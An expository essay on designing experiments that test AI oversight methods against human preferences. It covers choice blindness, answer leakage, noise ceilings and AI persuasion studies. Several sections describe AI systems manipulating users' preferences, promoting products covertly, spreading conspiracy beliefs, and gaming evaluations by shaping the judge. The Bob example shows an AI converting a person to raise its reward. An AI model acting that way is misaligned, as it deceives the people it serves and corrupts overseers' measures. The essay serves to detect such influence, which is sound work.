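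The stakes were low in both experiments, and many of Wu's pairs may have been hard to choose between. Someone who has chosen a weekend at the coast would surely notice a train ticket to the mountains. But two AI-written plans for the same weekend are much more like Wu's pairs of replies, so a participant could easily confirm the wrong one.

It hardly matters to the experimenter whether the participant missed the swap or was too polite to mention it, because the record shows approval either way. Suppose the displayed option is equally likely to be the one she chose or the one she rejected, and that participants never object to their real choices. If they also fail to object to 91 percent of swaps, then a lack of objection raises the chance that the displayed option is her real choice from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. Her approval depends almost entirely on being told that the choice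 was hers.

The experiment undermines the confirmation people give after choosing, so a held-out endorsement should be a choice between options, recorded before anyone tells the participant which one she supposedly chose. It doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Wu argues that people construct preferences as they label, but the experiment never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, so it can't show how stable their choices were.

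### When the AI knows something the sealed choice didn't

Suppose the participant reads a file that doesn't mention the nightclub under the coastal hotel, then seals her choice of the coast over the mountains. The AI learns about the nightclub from recent guest reviews and picks the mountains. This counts as an error, although she would probably thank the AI for it. Such errors will become more common as AIs know more that isn't in the file, so sealed choices can penalise the ability that makes the AI worth consulting.

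Letting the participant choose again after the AI has made its picks is a better remedy than giving them both the same file, which makes the scoring fair but removes much of the AI's advantage. Someone who doesn't know the AI's picks checks the new facts it relied on and sends her the accurate ones, stated plainly and without the AI's arguments or recommendation. The team then reports the score against both her first and second choices.

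Participants have to reconsider the matches as well as the mismatches, because revising only the mismatches can only raise the AI's score. Suppose the AI agrees with 70 of 100 sealed choices. After seeing the new facts, participants switch to the AI's pick in 12 of the 30 mismatches and away from it in 5 of the 70 matches, so the score becomes 77. If the team had asked only about the mismatches, the score would have been 82.

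### How the answer leaks

The AI may learn a sealed answer from a similar question without ever seeing the answer itself. If she tells the AI that she prefers a quiet seaside hotel to a busy mountain lodge, and a sealed pair offers almost the same choice, the AI only has to copy her earlier answer. Splitting the pairs at random makes this likely, because similar trips, such as those by the same tour company, may end up on both sides of the split. The team should keep each group of similar trips on one side. It can also score a simple program that copies her answer to the most similar practice question, and any method worth using should beat it.

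Decoy pairs test whether the AI has learned more than the preference a participant repeats most often. If she keeps saying that she loves the sea, some sealed pairs should include a seaside trip with a drawback she also cares about, such as a long bus ride. An AI that always picks the sea will do badly on these pairs if the bus ride puts her off. The team has to write the decoy pairs from her questionnaire before she makes her sealed choices, so that it can't tailor them to the AI's mistakes.

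Information can also leak in the other direction when people choose after the conversation, as they did in the three elicitation studies, because they may try to be consistent with what they told the AI. Handa and colleagues asked participants how much they had referred back to the conversation during the test, and it would be sensible to ask the same question in new experiments. Closing the chat window before the test is an even simpler precaution.

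Repeated testing on the same sealed answers also leaks them, as it does in weak-to-strong training. With 40 participants making 15 choices each, the best of 20 versions of a method that all guessed at random would typically score about 54 percent. The team should therefore open the sealed answers only once.

### Approval is easier to get than a choice

People will approve of many things that they wouldn't choose. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) measured both approval and choice in the same participants. In its film study, people made 20 choices between two films, and one group also saw the program's guesses about their tastes, which they could keep or remove. The researchers then built two profiles of each person, with and without this feedback, and asked which was better. People clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback and rated its predictions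 as more accurate. But the feedback did not improve predictions of choices that the researchers had held back. Accuracy was 0.7 points lower with it, a difference well within chance. In a parallel study of moral dilemmas, the same kind of feedback raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so the profile people approve of sometimes does predict their choices better. An experimenter who collected only approval couldn't tell whether the feedback had improved prediction.

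Ratings of one thing at a time can also miss differences between AIs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in four parallel markets, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the markets, each person was randomly assigned either the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Opus sold the same items for $3.64 more on average. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had used both models, 17 ranked the results Opus got them higher, without knowing which model had acted in each market. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the rankings are only weak evidence of a difference that the fairness ratings didn't show.

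A forced comparison is therefore the better measure, provided the alternatives are strong. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) had 41 people use two systems for finding a suitable chatbot side by side, with the systems' identities masked, and one of the two was a capable existing method rather than an easy target. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, show how much the choice of rival matters. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and showed them replies from four unlabelled models in random positions:

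| Model | Chosen as best first reply (percent) |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for the individual | 31.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5 |
| Not trained on these ratings | 22.0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7 |

Personal adjustment looks like a clear success when compared with the model that had no training on the ratings, but it adds only about three points over the model trained on everyone's ratings. Even with nearly 2,000 comparisons, that gain was of borderline statistical significance. An oversight experiment without a baseline trained on everyone's ratings could mistake a plan that pleases people in general for one that suits the participant.

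Forced comparisons also have biases. In the same study, each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6, and people also rewarded flattery. Position can matter too. Wu recalls an older experiment in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one, without mentioning position as a reason. The team should give all plans the same length and layout, and randomise their order separately for each participant. Randomising stops position bias from favouring any one method, though it doesn't remove the bias.

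One of the plans should be a decoy that the method produced for another participant. Suppose people say they would be happy with their own plan 85 percent of the time and with a stranger's plan 70 percent of the time (both figures are invented). Then most of the 85 percent reflects plans that would please almost anyone. Kirk and colleagues could have used a decoy when they showed participants the statements they had made two years earlier about how AI should behave. About 92 percent agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, but we don't know how many would have agreed with a stranger's sensible statement if told it was their own. Asking participants which plan seems made for them can't replace the decoy, because in 79 percent of trials people named the reply they liked best as the most personalised.

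### Swapping a few choices on purpose

The team can use Wu's trick to test how reliable its participants' confirmations are. After a participant has chosen one plan from each of ten pairs, the team shows her one plan from each pair, tells her it was her choice, and asks whether she still wants it. Two of the ten are plans she rejected. If she confirms those as readily as the other eight, the team shouldn't use confirmations as evidence of her preference, though her original choices may still be sound.

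The team has to run the check after recording every endorsement it will score. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that people can come to prefer an option once they believe they chose it, so an early swap could alter later answers. The team should then ask directly whether any of the plans looked wrong, since Grassi and colleagues found that people often notice a swap without mentioning it. The team also has to explain the deception, offer to delete the data, and book the trip the participant actually chose.

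Some ethics boards will not allow the deception. The team can then warn participants that a few of the plans will be wrong and ask them to find the errors. A warned participant will read more carefully than usual, so her success rate probably overstates how many swaps she would have caught without the warning. But if she still misses many of them, her unprompted approval is worth very little.

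## Checking whether the oversight method changed the preference

Most of the standards so far use a judgment the participant makes after talking to the AI. If the conversation sways both this reference judgment and her assisted choice, it can raise the score without helping her.

Suppose an adviser knows nothing about the participants and recommends the mountains to everyone. Out of 100 people, 50 would have chosen the mountains anyway. The adviser wins over 40 of the rest, and 36 of those still want the mountains after reading the file the next day (the numbers are invented):

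| Choice she would have made without the adviser | People | Choice with the adviser | Reference judgment | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 50 | Mountains | Mountains | 50 |
| Coast | 36 | Mountains | Mountains | 36 |
| Coast | 4 | Mountains | Coast | 0 |
| Coast | 10 | Coast | Coast | 10 |

The adviser scores 96 percent, though only 60 people made the choice they would have made without it. A better adviser, which led 75 people to the trip they would have chosen on reflection and changed nobody's reference judgment, would score only 75 percent. Experimenters can't fill in the first column for a real participant, because she either talks to the adviser or she doesn't, so they have to estimate the adviser's influence by comparing groups.

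### How far an AI can move people

Real advisers are less persuasive than this one, but they can still distort a score. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive from a real catalogue, and secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to promote. When a search page ranked the promoted books higher, readers picked one 22.4 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, readers picked one 61.2 percent of the time, and only 22.3 percent of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

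A conversation with an AI can change people's opinions too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy proposals, with 6,923 people. People rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points, and elite debaters with hours of paid preparation raised it by about 8. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of checkable claims than to the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

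These effects fade, but perhaps not before a delayed judgment is made. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. Someone who gives her reference judgment two weeks after a trip may therefore still be influenced by the AI.

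A smaller study found no fading over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of those above 5. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so asking them how persuasive it was would not have revealed its influence. But the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, which could explain the changes. Ratings of the comparison acts stayed steady, but they averaged 5.4 at the start and had little room for such drift. Teng and colleagues report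 that they ruled out this explanation with further analyses.

Everyday use of chatbots may have much less effect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The larger figure is the better guide for an oversight experiment, which is more like the single conversation because the participant sits down to discuss one decision with an AI.

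The team should check whether the oversight method influenced the person's choice, because changes in attitude can be a misleading guide to changes in choice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no relationship between how much a type of conversation raised support for a petition and how much it raised the number of people who signed.

### Changing the answers without changing the goal

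A reference judgment can also shift because people answer the question differently, even if they want the same thing as before. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such shifts in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Algorithms that learn from human comparisons assume some rule by which people compare things. The researchers tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule, rather than changing the rule to match how people compare things.

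Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move cost points, some squares gave or took points, and reaching a red marker earned 50. They then compared pairs of partial routes. Under one rule, the better route is the one with more points so far. Under the other, it is the one closer to the best possible play, even if its points come later. Everyone learned the same point values, so the goal stayed fixed while the researchers changed how they collected the comparisons:

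| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers fitting "points so far" (percent) | Answers fitting "best play" (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score beside each route | 39 to 43 | 48.6 to 75.3 | 55.9 to 75.8 |
| Trained people to use the rule | 10 | 53.7 to 75.5 | 68.8 to 75.4 |
| Trained people, then switched to another game | 10 | 60.0 to 86.3 | 72.9 to 72.6 |
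| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8 to 65.2 | 69.9 to 68.7 |

In each cell, the first number is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence. The question was reworded only slightly, from "Which path do you prefer?" for the control group to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the group steered toward judging paths by the points earned so far. In a version of the game with random jumps, neither of two new wordings moved people significantly toward the rule it was meant to promote, but one moved them toward the other rule.

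The training results are less surprising than they look, because the trained group was asked which path had "the highest score so far" and no longer which route they preferred. They also had mixed feelings about the rule, rating how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The results are also less certain than hundreds of answers would suggest, because most groups had only nine or ten people.

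An oversight method can unintentionally have a similar effect. A participant who has just judged a debate may treat "Which trip do you want?" as "Which trip had the better arguments?" The wording of the reference question and the layout of the file should therefore be the same in every arm. If one method teaches people to score trips on a checklist, the team should put the checklist away before asking the reference question.

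### Whose preferences, and at what time?

Choosing the right moment to ask the person what she prefers might avoid the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each action. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ.

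In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. By the third exposure the total is positive, so an AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him. Bob would never want this before the conversion but always would after it, so no course of action is best by both sets of preferences.

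Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a problem with relying on a person's original wishes. In it, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, and an AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he gets.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

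| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The ones she has at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please, as with Bob |
| The ones she has at the end | The AI can shape the judge that will assess it |
| The ones she had at the start | She can't change her mind, and may end up like Derek |
| The ones she would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping her improve on them |
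| The ones she has at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The ones she has now, looking only one step ahead | The AI may offer clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

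The last answer is the proposal of Carroll and colleagues mentioned earlier, which they call "unambiguous desirability". In symbols, an AI's policy π is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ she could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Bob's AI fails because the original Bob would be worse off. But never showing him conspiracy theories is then the only acceptable policy.

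Several of these answers correspond to standards an experimenter might use. A delayed judgment relies on the participant's preferences at the end, and a sealed choice relies on those at the start. A control group that never meets the AI provides an estimate of the preferences people would have had without it. Each standard has the same weakness as the answer it corresponds to. The examples are small and deliberately awkward, so they show that every answer can fail but not how often. When the choice is between two weekend trips, a participant's earlier and later preferences may usually agree. The team still has to check, because the cases where they disagree are the ones in which influence can raise the score.

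### A control arm that never meets the method

Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from what would have happened without the AI. If a person's states of mind over time are θ₀, θ₁ and so on, the AI influences her if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

so that her preferences have a different chance of developing in some way than they would if the AI did nothing. An experiment can estimate one part of this difference, the change in what people finally choose. The reading-only arm from the sandwiching design supplies the comparison, and a further arm helps to explain it:

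1. The team assigns participants at random to the oversight method, a fact sheet or reading only.
2. People in the first arm talk to the AI. Each person in the second gets a plain list of the facts the AI gave somebody in the first, after a checker has removed errors, arguments and recommendations. People in the third get neither.
3. The next day, everyone reads the same file for the same length of time and answers the same question.

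Suppose 50 percent of the reference judgments favor the mountains in the reading-only arm, 62 percent in the fact-sheet arm and 70 percent in the method arm. The 12-point difference between the first two arms could come from information. The further 8 points in the method arm come from something else in the conversation, such as errors, emphasis, flattery or pressure. They count against the method unless the team can show that the extra conversation helped people understand the facts. If the method arm were also at 62 percent, the team would have no sign of influence beyond the facts.

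This test has two weaknesses. The AI chose which facts to mention, so a slanted selection carries over to the fact sheet. Pushes in opposite directions also cancel out, as in the sandwiching design. Participants may ask their own chatbot about the trips overnight, so the team should ask whether they did.

### A coin toss for the stronger advocate

In a debate, the team can deal with cancelling effects by deciding the direction of the push itself:

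1. For each participant, a coin toss decides which trip gets the stronger advocate.
2. The participant judges the debate and chooses a trip.
3. She reads the file the next day and gives her reference judgment.
4. The team compares people whose stronger advocate argued for the mountains with people whose stronger advocate argued for the coast.

The two advocates can be copies of one model, with one restricted to make it weaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human typing speed and messages of about 55 words, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. A wider gap in strength, such as from using a much smaller model on one side, would make the test more sensitive.

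The coin flip that assigns the stronger advocate is unrelated to which trip suits whom, so across the whole group it shouldn't affect what people want. If 58 percent choose the mountains when the mountains had the stronger advocate and 46 percent when the coast did, the coin flip has shifted the outcome by 12 points. That counts against the debate, which is supposed to favor the better case regardless of who argues it. The shift is less serious if it disappears once people have read the file, because the reference judgment is still usable. If it persists, part of the agreement between the post-debate judgment and the reference judgment comes from the coin flip.

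The stronger advocate will probably mention more facts, and a participant may remember them. So that the team doesn't mistake the effect of those facts for pressure, it should add every accurate fact from either side to the file before the participant reads it. With 400 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for a 12-point difference runs from about 5 to 19 points, so a small study could easily miss a difference of that size.

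A single adviser needs only a slight change. The coin decides which trip it recommends, as it decided which books Salvi and colleagues promoted.

### Telling the participant and asking again

After the reference judgment, the team tells the participant which trip had the stronger advocate, how the team made it stronger, and which of its claims were false or one-sided. It then asks her to choose once more, and books the trip she picks. Everyone gets this debrief, including people who resisted the stronger advocate. The results might look like this (again invented):

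| Chose the mountains (percent) | Mountains had the stronger advocate | Coast had the stronger advocate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the debate | 62 | 44 | 18 points |
| Reference judgment | 58 | 46 | 12 points |
| After the debrief | 54 | 49 | 5 points |

The fall from 12 points to 5 counts against the method because it means some people no longer stood by their reference judgment once they knew how they had reached it. If the difference went below zero, people would be overcorrecting, perhaps out of annoyance at the steering. If it stayed at 12, the result would be ambiguous, because people might have come to like the trip for good reasons, or they might be defending it, as people in choice-blindness experiments sometimes defend choices they never made.

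The book study shows this ambiguity. Readers could keep their book or take $1, and they decided again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with 1.2 in the search group. Only 30 to 39 percent had initially kept their book, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up, though Salvi and colleagues call the fall modest and conclude that people largely stood by their choices. The researchers didn't ask which book people would now choose, so we don't know how many would have switched to another one. An oversight experiment should repeat the original choice between the two trips.

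### When is a change of mind learning?

The tests can show that a method changed people's preferences, but they can't always show whether it should have. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Telling the participant about the nightclub under the coastal hotel is clearly persuasion and inventing the nightclub is clearly manipulation, but many cases fall in between. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in the Bob example can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. For example, the AI could have introduced him to opera instead of conspiracy theories. Comparing preferences before and after therefore can't settle whether the influence was acceptable, so researchers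 have looked at how the change came about.

The simplest proposal allows an AI to change someone's mind only with true information. Some evidence suggests that this removes much of the danger. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that argued against conspiracy theories was about as effective when it disclosed its persuasive goal, and lost much of its effect only when it had to argue without factual evidence, so the people it persuaded seem to have learned something.

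A selection of true facts can still mislead, as when an AI describes the mountain views at length and barely mentions the coast. Facts can show whether a conspiracy theory is true, but a choice between trips depends on how much weight the participant gives each fact. The team can ask someone who hasn't seen the results to check whether the AI left out anything important, but that person must then decide what is important to the participant.

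Under another proposal, the change is legitimate if the participant still approves after learning exactly how the AI influenced her. This respects her authority over her own life, and the debrief already collects the evidence. But someone whom the AI has converted, such as Bob, would pass this test, just as he would pass Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement. People can also be poor judges of the process while it is going on. Costello's participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them. Asking for approval in advance, as the team does with the target specification, avoids the problem of converted participants, provided that people know the method can change their minds. But someone who has never had such a conversation may underestimate its influence, so approval both before and after is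 better evidence than either alone.

A third check is whether the new preference survives a good argument against it. People may not supply that argument themselves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The team would therefore have to supply the argument, for example by having an AI argue for whichever trip the participant has just rejected.

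A persuasive enough opponent can also talk people out of sound preferences. Someone who has loved the sea all her life might change her mind after 14 minutes, while someone the AI has misled might be too stubborn to. Experimenters can allow for this by giving the reading-only arm the same counter-argument. If 15 percent of that arm switch trips and 35 percent of the method arm do, the method has produced preferences that are easier to overturn than those people form by reading. Equal rates would suggest that people hold the new preferences just as firmly, but a skilled manipulator could also produce that result by preparing them for the objections.

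## Scoring against a noisy standard and comparing standards

A participant's answers can vary from one day to the next even when nobody tries to persuade her, so a method can disagree with her reference judgment and still be right. To score a method fairly, the team needs to know how often people contradict their own reference judgments.

### How often people contradict themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

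In the larger of the two studies, 52 participants gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three pairs that divided people. Only five people never departed from their usual answers. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency. When a pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it in under 2 percent of cases. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answers, and they were less consistent when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

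These figures measure how often people departed from their usual answer, which was about 13 percent of the time on the divisive pairs. Two randomly chosen answers from the same person would disagree more often, about a fifth of the time, because either one could be the unusual answer.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of real change in the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of similar kidney choices. On average, people departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models from two sessions made the same predictions less often when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random slips would lower agreement equally at any interval,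 so some people's preferences were probably drifting.

Keswani and colleagues then sorted people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer details of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An experimenter would want to ignore a change caused by fatigue but respect one caused by reflection. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, so an oversight experiment should ask participants to explain their reversals.

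Neural networks trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. An oversight method could similarly score badly with some participants because their answers vary, even if it serves them well.

Other kinds of question give results similar to those for hypothetical patients, which have little in common with a weekend trip. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) puts average consistency in repeated risky choices at about 75 to 85 percent. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building AI simulations of more than 2,000 people, reports average retest accuracy of 81.7 percent over 17 tasks, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions.

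### Dividing by a person's own consistency

One way to allow for this inconsistency is to compare how well a model reproduces people's answers with how well they reproduce their own. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had GPT-4o imitate them using the transcripts. The simulated people answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The real people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

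The simulations matched people's original answers 68.85 percent of the time, and people matched their own 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing each simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency gave an average normalized accuracy of 0.85. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 in a later revision of the paper. Given both interviews and survey answers, it matched people's original answers 72.8 percent of the time, while people matched their own 79.5 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.92.

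This measure is easy to understand, but it makes weak methods look better than they are. In the revised paper, random guessing was right 35 percent of the time, which becomes 0.44 after division. A simulation given only basic facts such as age, race and political views scored 0.77. A normalized accuracy of 1 also doesn't mean the model is perfect, because the measure compares the model with a person whose two sets of answers both contain mistakes.

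### The noise ceiling

Suppose the participant has a considered preference between two trips, and each time she reports it there is a probability *e* that she gives the wrong answer. If the mistakes are independent, her two reports agree when both are right or both are wrong:

retest agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

With *e* at 10 percent, both reports are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so they agree 82 percent of the time. The team observes the agreement and needs to work backwards. If the agreement is *a*, then

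*e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

A method that always picked the trip she prefers would match a single report whenever that report was right. It would therefore score 1 − *e*, or 90 percent, which is called the *noise ceiling*. The ceiling is higher than the retest agreement because only one of the two answers being compared here contains mistakes. On Park's measure, this method would score 90/82, or 1.10.

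The survey questions in Park's study usually had more than two possible answers, so the formula needs adjusting. If people's mistakes spread evenly over the other options, retest agreement of 81.25 percent implies a ceiling of about 90 percent. The original simulations then reached about 77 percent of the ceiling, compared with 85 percent when dividing by retest agreement.

### Calculating the gap recovered

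The share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

gap recovered = (method's score − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose participants' quick judgments match their reference judgments 70 percent of the time, and choices made with the oversight method match 78 percent of the time. The answer depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Calculation | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
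| Perfect agreement, 100 percent | 8/30 | 27 percent |
| Noise ceiling, 90 percent | 8/20 | 40 percent |
| Retest agreement, 82 percent | 8/12 | 67 percent |

Using 100 percent blames the method for mistakes in the record. Using 82 percent usually gives it too much credit.

The team can check the 40 percent by estimating how often each set of choices matches the preference itself. If a share *q* of the choices are right, they match the record with probability *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*. A 70 percent match therefore means 75 percent of the quick judgments were right, and a 78 percent match means 85 percent of the assisted choices were. The method closed 10 of the 25 points between 75 and 100 percent, which is again 40 percent.

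The same formula gives a gap recovered of about 43 percent for Park's revised results when the weak baseline is the simulations that knew only basic facts. That is much less impressive than a normalized accuracy of 0.92, though both figures describe the same simulations.

Because the ceiling is an estimate, the team should also publish the uncorrected scores. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which compares AI models with human behaviour, reports uncorrected correlations and shows the ceiling beside them. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) shows how a ceiling can be too high. One common version of the ceiling compares each participant with a group average that includes that participant, so with 61 people, pure noise would produce a ceiling of 0.128. An oversight team would inflate its ceiling in the same way if it compared each participant with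 a majority that included her own vote.

### How many preferences really changed

If quick and reference judgments match 70 percent of the time, they differ in 30 percent of cases. It would be wrong to conclude that 30 percent of people changed their minds. With a 10 percent error rate in each judgment, noise alone would make 18 percent of them differ. If a share *c* of preferences really changed, then

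share that differ = 0.18(1 − *c*) + 0.82*c*

The second term covers changed preferences, which show up as differences unless exactly one of the two reports is wrong. Setting the total to 0.30 gives *c* = 0.12/0.64, so only about 19 percent of preferences actually changed.

This assumes that quick and considered judgments are equally noisy, which is unlikely. Suppose people make mistakes in 20 percent of their quick judgments and 5 percent of their considered ones. Noise alone would then make the two judgments differ in 23 percent of cases, so if they differed in 30 percent, about 13 percent of preferences would have changed. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) describes a similar problem in experiments that test whether choosing changes preferences. If making a choice leads people to think harder about what they already like, their later rankings become less noisy, and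 the usual measures show a change even though nobody's preferences changed. The team therefore needs separate retests for quick and considered judgments.

Noise in the quick judgments also lets an oversight method raise its score without changing anyone's mind. In the example with equal error rates, suppose the AI only gets people to slow down until they report their original preference without mistakes. The match with the reference judgments rises from 70 to 75 percent. Five of the method's eight points could therefore come from the ten minutes of thinking time rather than from anything the AI said. The retest arm can show whether this happened if its participants also get ten minutes to think about the one-line descriptions.

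### Asking twice in each session

When someone answers a question differently two weeks later, she may have made a slip or changed her mind. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) describes a way to separate the two, developed for choices between gambles. The experimenter asks each question at least twice in every session, mixed in with other questions. If someone contradicts herself within a session, the analysis treats it as random error, on the assumption that her preference hasn't had time to change. Extra contradictions between sessions are evidence of real change. For example, if people agree with themselves 82 percent of the time within a session but 75 percent across two weeks, about 11 percent of preferences changed.

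It helps to look at the whole pattern of answers. Suppose each participant gives two quick judgments and two considered judgments on the same pair of trips, with an error rate of 10 percent throughout:

| Pattern of answers | Nobody's preference changed | 19 percent changed |
|---|---|---|
| The same trip all four times | 65.6 percent | 53.6 percent |
| One trip in both quick judgments, the other in both considered judgments | 1.6 percent | 13.6 percent |
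| A contradiction within at least one pair of judgments | 32.8 percent | 32.8 percent |

People rarely switch cleanly from one trip to the other unless their preferences really change, so counting these switches distinguishes change from noise much better than comparing one quick judgment with one considered judgment could. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) provides a free program that estimates both change and noise from such patterns.

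*Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* tested the method on simulated data in which people with certain preferences made more mistakes than others, and the method underestimated how common those preferences were. If people who want the coast are more easily confused by the file than people who want the mountains, the team will underestimate how many people want the coast.

The participant may also remember her answer from a few minutes earlier. This is less of a problem when she makes quick judgments on dozens of similar pairs than when each judgment takes 20 minutes of reading. For considered judgments, the team may have to ask again the next day and accept that a few people will have changed their minds.

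### When mistakes are uneven or shared

The formulas assume that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every decision. But Boerstler's participants were almost perfectly consistent on some pairs and much less consistent on others. Suppose a participant is certain about 64 percent of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Her retest agreement is still 82 percent, but the ceiling is also 82 percent, because no method can predict her random choices. If mistakes are independent but uneven, the ceiling is between 82 and 90 percent, and the share of the gap recovered is between 40 and 67 percent.

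The kidney data suggest that the simple formula is usable. Retest agreement on the divisive pairs was about 80 percent, and the formula turns that into a ceiling of about 89 percent. This is close to the actual figure: a method that always gave each person's usual answer would have matched about 87 percent of the responses.

Repeated mistakes push the estimate the other way. The participant might misread the same train time in both sittings or, as *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* warns, remember her earlier choice and try to be consistent with it. If she makes mistakes in 10 percent of her reports but repeats half of them, her retest agreement rises to 90 percent. The team will then estimate the ceiling at about 95 percent instead of the true 90, and the gap recovered at 32 percent instead of the true 40.

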